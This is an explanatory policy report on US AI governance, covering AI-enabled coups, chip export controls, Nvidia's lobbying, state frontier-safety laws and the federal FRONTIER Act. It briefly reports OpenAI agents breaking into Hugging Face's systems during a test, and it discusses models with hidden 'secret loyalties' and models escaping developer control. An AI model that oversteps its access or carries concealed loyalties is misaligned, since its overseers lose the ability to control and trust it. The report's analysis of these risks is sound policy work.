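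*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence, the successor to AGI, would give one state a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to prevent that state from getting it, by force if necessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly predicts that a conspicuous American project would provoke sabotage by China. A supporter of the project can reply that China might race anyway, in which case American restraint would only give away the lead. That reply depends on evidence about Chinese intentions, which Lovely found missing from the commission's report.

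### Could it concentrate power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power within a country. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could manage without them. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly deploy military and government systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone with access to training could give a system a secret loyalty that it acts on later. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. Centralising development under the government would make this last danger worse, because there would be fewer independent projects whose staff could notice and resist.

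Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that AI will give anyone such a sudden advantage, because institutions adopt new technology slowly. If Anthropic describes Mythos 5's abilities accurately, that view is harder to hold about hacking, but commanding an army or running a ministry without people is a much larger step. Another reply is that companies are no safer. Nobody elected their chief executives, and the coup paper counts them among the people who might seize power. It recommends that governments oversee developers more closely, partly by giving both the legislature and the executive enough technical expertise to do so.

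By this argument, Anthropic chose sensible limits to defend in its dispute with the Pentagon, even if it could not enforce them. Mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers are two of the things a would-be dictator would most want. But the Pentagon also has a point, because an army should worry about secret loyalties, the hidden aims a supplier can train into its systems. The remedy is inspection of the models by people who answer to neither the company nor the president, which banning one company does not provide.

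Davidson and his co-authors advise governments to buy AI from several suppliers, to forbid uses that serve one faction, and to avoid a single central project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. Hegseth's policy goes against the first two recommendations. In January 2026 he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", and he then excluded a supplier that wanted two exceptions. Under this policy, the law is the only protection against factional use, and Amodei complained that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

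## What have export controls on chips achieved?

The Commerce Department used its export powers on computer chips long before it used them on Fable 5. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), American governments have tightened controls on China's access to advanced semiconductors since 2018. Officials mainly wanted to slow China's military and keep an American lead in computing, rather than to make AI safer. Still, chip controls are the most ambitious attempt so far to influence AI development in a country where American law does not apply. Nvidia, the company with the most to lose, spent years fighting them.

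### A supply chain with few suppliers

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised processors that run for weeks or months. Unlike software, which anyone can copy, these processors have to be made in factories that very few companies can build or supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and its main American rivals are AMD and Google. Nvidia owns no factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. It prints their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

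American law can reach these foreign companies because they rely on American parts and software. In 2020 the department used its "foreign-produced direct product rule" against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Any firm in any country that used American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei came under American export controls. The Biden administration also negotiated matching controls on chipmaking tools with Japan and the Netherlands. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019.

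Finished chips are harder to control than the lithography machines used to make them, because a chip fits in a suitcase and anyone can use it. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second.

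Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. It cut the speed of the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second but didn't reduce the arithmetic speed that counts towards the score. The H800 scored more than three times the threshold and was still legal to export. Slower links make training harder because thousands of chips have to share their results, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips communicate less. DeepSeek did this when it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model that underlies R1.

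In October 2023 the department dropped the link test. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and lower limits applied to chips with a high score for their size, so that a maker could not avoid the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and the limit for a chip of its density was 2,400. Nvidia gave it fast memory, which helps a model answer users quickly, so the H20 was more useful than its score suggests.

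| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Required from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Required from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Required from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Required; case-by-case review from January 2026 |

Nvidia broke no law by doing this. Engineers can design chips to stay just within any precise limit, and the department took a year to correct its first limit and longer to correct its second. The Congressional Research Service adds that controls are slow to write, which can give Chinese firms advance warning to stockpile. A vaguer standard would have been harder to design around, but it would have given the department the kind of discretion that made the Fable 5 order so hard to predict.

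### Whose idea was it?

People who want to influence AI through government sometimes cite the October 2022 export rule as their greatest success. Specialists outside government had been publishing related proposals for several years. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2019 with $55 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), by the center's Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued for restricting exports of chipmaking machines. In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, urged the government to work with the Dutch and the Japanese to deny China advanced lithography tools.

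Several of these people then entered government. Jason Matheny, the center's founding director and a member of the commission, took a senior White House post on technology and national security in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, a fellow at the center, became senior director for technology on the National Security Council staff, and Khan joined the staff too.

Their careers and proposals are on the public record, but their effect on the rule is harder to establish because the drafting papers are not public. The agreement with Japan and the Netherlands closely matches the commission's recommendations. But the first Trump administration had already used export controls against Huawei and pressed the Dutch over ASML before most of the proposals appeared, so officials were moving in this direction without them. The rule also departed from the proposals. Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep buying imported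 chips, with bans on particular users, while the rule cut the whole country off from the best chips. The commission had aimed to stay two generations ahead of China, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough.

The specialists probably had more influence on how the rule worked than on whether it was adopted. The government already wanted to hold China back, but it needed staff who knew which machines and performance figures mattered, and the center had trained some. This fits Allan Dafoe's view that most of the value of research lies in competent advisers and their connections.

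### Nvidia's campaign

The second Trump administration first tightened the controls. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in July it promised to grant licences. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump the week before. Huang called the controls a "failure" that had helped Huawei (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). But his visit may have mattered less than China's decision to hold back rare-earth minerals, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent admitted that the H20 had been a "negotiating chip" in trade talks.

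In August the government agreed to take 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export statute forbids charging for licences.

Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's score. The government's share rose to 25 per cent. It took the form of an import duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Each chip had to go from Taiwan to the United States for inspection before being sent to China. This arrangement may have been meant to avoid the ban on export taxes.

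A January 2026 rule required the department to review applications for such licences case by case, rather than presume that it would refuse them. Applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). China could buy at most half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

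Nvidia's influence is easier to document in Congress. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American buyers claim AI chips before any went to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led the lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed from the 2025 defence bill. Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. White House support may have been decisive, however.

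The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang also told senators he had donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago. These gifts at least bought him goodwill, but they don't prove that he bought a licence. The same standard should apply here as for the think tanks.

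### Approved but not shipped

The department keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders could not see how it was applying the January rule. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export statute to publish the records. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

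Companies asked to send China more than 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department approved 879,868, all of them Nvidia H200s or AMD's equivalent. Of the 54 applications, the department approved 21, returned 9 without action, rejected 1 and was still considering 23, according to the Russian article *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). It had not approved Nvidia's two largest requests, for 610,000 chips for Alibaba and 508,000 for a ByteDance unit in Malaysia.

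The department therefore rarely refused outright, but it did hold back most of the volume. Critics focused on the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, together received 272,000 of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former official, called that share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

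None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. In July a Commerce official told the committee that deliveries had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. The Chinese government had its own reasons to limit purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese regulators considered making companies buy domestic chips as a condition of importing H200s, and China had already raised security concerns about the H20. So the December 2025 reversal gave China far fewer chips than either side expected, though the American licensing rules were probably not the main reason.

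### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

Licences apply only to buyers who ask for them. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a large Nvidia customer, and since 2024 American investigators have been examining whether it diverted chips to China. It denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it broke the law. The New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. China calls the spying accusation groundless. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

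The timing of the Megaspeed affair matters more for policy than the affair itself. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, the US Commerce Department requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed the following month. The department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, the blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence for American goods, until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025.

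Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* account that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman says the department followed proper procedure. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions, but have not shown that they did.

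At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. Senators reminded him that he had told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion". By then his general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed, but Huang said he learned of that decision only later, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

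Smuggling is hard to measure. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres without importing them. The Commerce Department moved to close that gap with an interim rule on 16 November 2026, four years after the first chip limits.

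### The defence bill

Congress can put chip controls into statute, so that a president can't trade them away in negotiations. Mast's amendment of June 2026 would add a section on chip exports to the 2018 Act (House Rules Committee, 2026). His AI Overwatch Act had passed his committee by 42 votes to 2 in January, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). The Nvidia scandal then gave the bill's supporters a much better chance of passing it.

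Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three measures to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to Eastland. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation beyond the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking tools, first through talks with allies and then by extending American controls to foreign companies. The tool companies won one concession. They will need permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier draft would have banned.

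Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, but the final text had not appeared by 4 December. Both houses must still pass the bill and Trump must sign it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Eastland describes the main provision as a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent. If Eastland is right, this part of the statute may last little longer than an agency rule. Trump has also said repeatedly that he opposes these sales, so the ban would commit him to something he already supports.

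Nvidia and others in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

### Time bought or rivals encouraged?

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which supports the controls, says the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues gives the same American share and about 15 per cent for China, but it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Neither figure measures the effect of the controls, since American companies had also spent far more on data centres.

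Chinese chip production is better evidence of what the controls have achieved. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private estimates were several times higher. Applicants may ask for more chips than they expect to get, but the applications for 3.4 million American chips in six months still suggest that Chinese firms wanted far more than their own industry could supply. The approved chips alone would have been enough for about 430 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3.

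Supporters of the controls attribute China's chip shortage mainly to the limits on chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The Select Committee cites a report that Beijing was rationing factory capacity to fill Huawei's orders first. Huawei also used intermediaries to have chips made at TSMC, which suggests that Chinese factories could not make enough.

Huang argues that the controls gave Huawei a market. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is partly right. Chinese internet companies that used to prefer Nvidia now have a reason to buy Huawei's chips and help improve them. Trump similarly defended the H200 sales by saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips. But selling more chips would not have ended Beijing's effort to build a world-leading chip industry, which began in 2014, long before the controls. Beijing also limited purchases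 of American chips even when Washington allowed them.

The two sides could both be right, over different periods. As an invented example, suppose that without controls China imports 100 units of computing power a year and makes 20, with its own output growing by 10 units a year. With controls, it smuggles in 20 and makes 20, but its output grows by 25 units a year because Chinese buyers have nowhere else to go. China's annual supply is then smaller with controls for the first six years and larger from the seventh, while its cumulative supply is larger from the twelfth. If limits on chipmaking tools hold the growth to 15 units a year, annual supply does not become larger with controls until the eighteenth year. Banning chips without restricting tools therefore helps Chinese manufacturers most, and someone who expects the decisive years for AI to come soon should value the controls more than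 someone who expects them in the 2040s.

The controls' effect on model quality is less clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can test this. Chinese developers also learn from published research and from other companies' models, so they can catch up in quality even with too few chips to serve many users or run many experiments. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money, which is evidence against the claim that the controls failed.

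For people whose main concern is safety, the value of a longer American lead depends on how developers use it. Developers could spend a few extra months on testing, but the chip controls don't require them to.

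## How does a safety proposal become law?

American laws on how developers must manage the risks of their models began in the states. California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. Its main requirements were a written safety plan, outside audits, reports of serious incidents and a way to stop a dangerous model. Some of these have since become law in California, New York and Illinois, and all four appear in a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

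### SB 1047

In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means it brings the proposal to a legislator, usually helps write it, and organises support. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists three sponsors for State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, which began as a student group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. None of them builds AI models, and they had a say in the text before any company did.

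The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. With 30,000 chips, such a training run would take:

10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

Few companies could afford this in 2024. DeepSeek's V3 needed roughly a thirtieth as many operations.

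A developer above the threshold would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents and be able to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

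Opponents of the bill included OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*) and the main technology trade groups. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted by KQED, feared that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". His objection was weak as stated, because the bill's cost threshold exempted almost every start-up. A start-up that relied on a large company's open-weight models had a better reason to worry, because the bill might have made that company stop publishing them. Four academics who supported the bill, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called it "remarkably light-touch".

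The trade groups also said that the matter belonged to the federal government. They argued in an August 2024 letter to legislators, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), that Washington was already acting. They cited draft guidance that the Commerce Department had issued under President Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order less than five months after the letter.

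Companies influenced the bill by bargaining as well as by opposing it. In August, after Anthropic proposed changes, Wiener dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

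Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this objection supports a wider bill. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he probably objected more to SB 1047's duties and liability than to its threshold. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two thirds of each house, but the bill's 49 votes in the Assembly were five short, and California had not overridden a governor for more than 40 years.

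### The report Newsom asked for

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would advise the state on what to do instead. According to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, he asked them for "workable guardrails" based on an empirical analysis of what frontier models can do and what risks they bring. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so nobody could easily dismiss the group as supporters of the bill.

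The group published its final report in June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also called for outside researchers to test models, with legal protection for those who did so in good faith. It did not endorse a particular bill. The group based its argument partly on the history of tobacco companies, which had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. It thought that disclosure backed by independent checks could prevent a repetition.

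Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the report appeared, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Both ideas had been in SB 1047, but the report let Newsom sign them on the advice of experts he had chosen himself. It must also have helped that the duties were lighter than those in SB 1047. Because the expert backing and the lighter duties came at the same time, nobody can say how much the report contributed on its own.

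SB 53 adopted the recommendations on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers, but not the one on outside testing. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, while the final text only requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators. In July 2025 the bill still protected contractors as well as employees, according to the California State Assembly's privacy committee. The final amendments, listed in a later Assembly analysis, removed the protection for contractors, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements made in good faith. They also let companies keep risk assessments of models used internally out of public view and give the state confidential summaries. This was a loss because developers use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can examine them.

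Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade groups continued to oppose it. The Assembly approved it by 45 votes to 7, according to the California Legislature, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Copies in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with language based on California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. California's law made New York's easier to sign, but it also meant that companies had a weaker text to ask for.

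Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026 and restored outside audits, which California had dropped.

| Law | Who bears the main duties | Main duties | Change from earlier texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety plan; report on new models; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | No audits, no shutdown duty, no liability for harm |
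| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Faster reports; a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Publish a safety plan; report incidents; undergo outside audits | Audits restored |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later. SB 53 carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.02 per cent of annual revenue for a company that makes $5 billion a year. A developer will therefore fear the publicity, or a later and harsher law, more than the fine.

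California's SB 53 has changed what companies publish. Anthropic released a compliance framework shortly before the law took effect, and other large developers published theirs. There is much less evidence that the law has changed how they test models. Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to codify voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, so it was unlikely to change the leading companies much. It matters more for a company that wants to abandon its commitments quietly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI said it had complied.

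The allegation points to a weakness in SB 53. The law lets the state fine a company for breaking its own plan but doesn't say how good the plan must be, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less.

### Washington against the states

While the states were copying one another, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. According to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz led an attempt to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was part of a large budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That vote exaggerates the support for state regulation, because a compromise among Republicans had collapsed the day before, and even Cruz voted to remove the measure once it was plainly lost. But the coalition that defeated it was broad. According to the consumer group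 Public Citizen, quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), the coalition included social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and politicians of both parties. Most of them cared more about children and consumers than about catastrophic risk.

In November 2025 Trump and the House majority leader tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

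Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and made states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in response that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order cannot do so by itself, because preemption requires a federal statute or an agency rule based on one. But lawsuits and the loss of federal money can make a state give up a law that no court has struck down.

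In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop a bill. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed HB 286, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia's defiance did not seem to put off voters, who in June chose him over a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

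### A law undone before it took full effect

Colorado's AI Act dealt more with discrimination than with catastrophic risk. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but said he had reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Legislators could not agree on changes, and in 2025 they postponed the start from February to June 2026.

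Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued to block the law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports.

The lawsuits were probably not the main cause, since Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes for two years, but they made the old version harder to keep. The long delay before the law took effect also mattered. Companies had not yet reorganised their work to comply, nobody had benefited from the law, and its opponents needed only one ordinary bill to replace it. SB 53, by contrast, took effect three months after Newsom signed it. The argument that statutes last because they are hard to repeal is therefore weaker for a statute that has not yet taken effect, especially in a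 state where one party controls the legislature and the governor has doubts.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety plans, incident reports and twice-yearly audits for the largest developers with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers at DLA Piper who thought the safety provisions drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If so, the groups that sponsored the California bills influenced the federal draft through state law, two years after the veto.

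The ban on state laws drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. His group also ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers also opposed the ban in a letter.

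The two authors took comments for seven weeks, split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They had narrowed the preemption to catastrophic risk, leaving states free to legislate on privacy, consumer protection and children's safety. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this met the main concern of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft and now supports the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also supported it. In the office's *What They're Saying*, he called the new text "very much a step in the right direction" but added that important issues remained.

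The bill puts developers in three tiers, and each tier also bears the duties of those below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

| Tier | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun or finished training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
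| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records |

An auditor checks whether the company follows its plan, and a verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier addresses the weakness in SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to assess whether a plan is adequate. Fines are also higher, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

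The verifier's standard is rather loose, however. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. To use invented numbers, if a model were expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion and the model would pass. The people who would suffer the damage may not be those who enjoy the benefits. Developers also choose and pay their verifiers, who are immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, which may be a better deterrent than lawsuits.

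The threshold is also flawed because the under secretary for AI security, a new Commerce Department official, can raise it from 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. Newsom's complaint about small models is stronger against this bill than it was against SB 1047, because training has become more efficient since 2024.

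### Emergency orders

SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary decide to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways. These include helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaping its developer's control.

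A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Violators would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators up to ten years in prison.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have learned more than it did from the June letter about Fable 5. The secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and to justify the order at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one. But Anthropic could hardly have gone to court any sooner, because courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days.

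The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers less than it seems to, because an administration could still use export controls and cite foreign access or another national security concern. Under the bill, a developer could sue and argue that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, and a judge would then have to decide what had motivated the officials.

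The power might have been useful in July 2026, when, during a test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, responded by asking for a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He did not get the vote that month. Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

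### From a ceiling to a floor

The July version still bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the preemption would start at once and never expire, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's text includes no delay for the preemption clause, but it gives companies a year after enactment to publish their safety plans. California could therefore lose the power to enforce SB 53 long before the federal duties began. AVERI, an AI-auditing research institute that praised the bill, asked that the state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

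The industry argues for one rulebook because companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different ones. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's count includes AI bills of every kind. On frontier safety, the states have so far copied one another closely, and a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will usually have met California's as well. The industry's argument will become stronger if the states' requirements diverge, as they have begun to do on audits.

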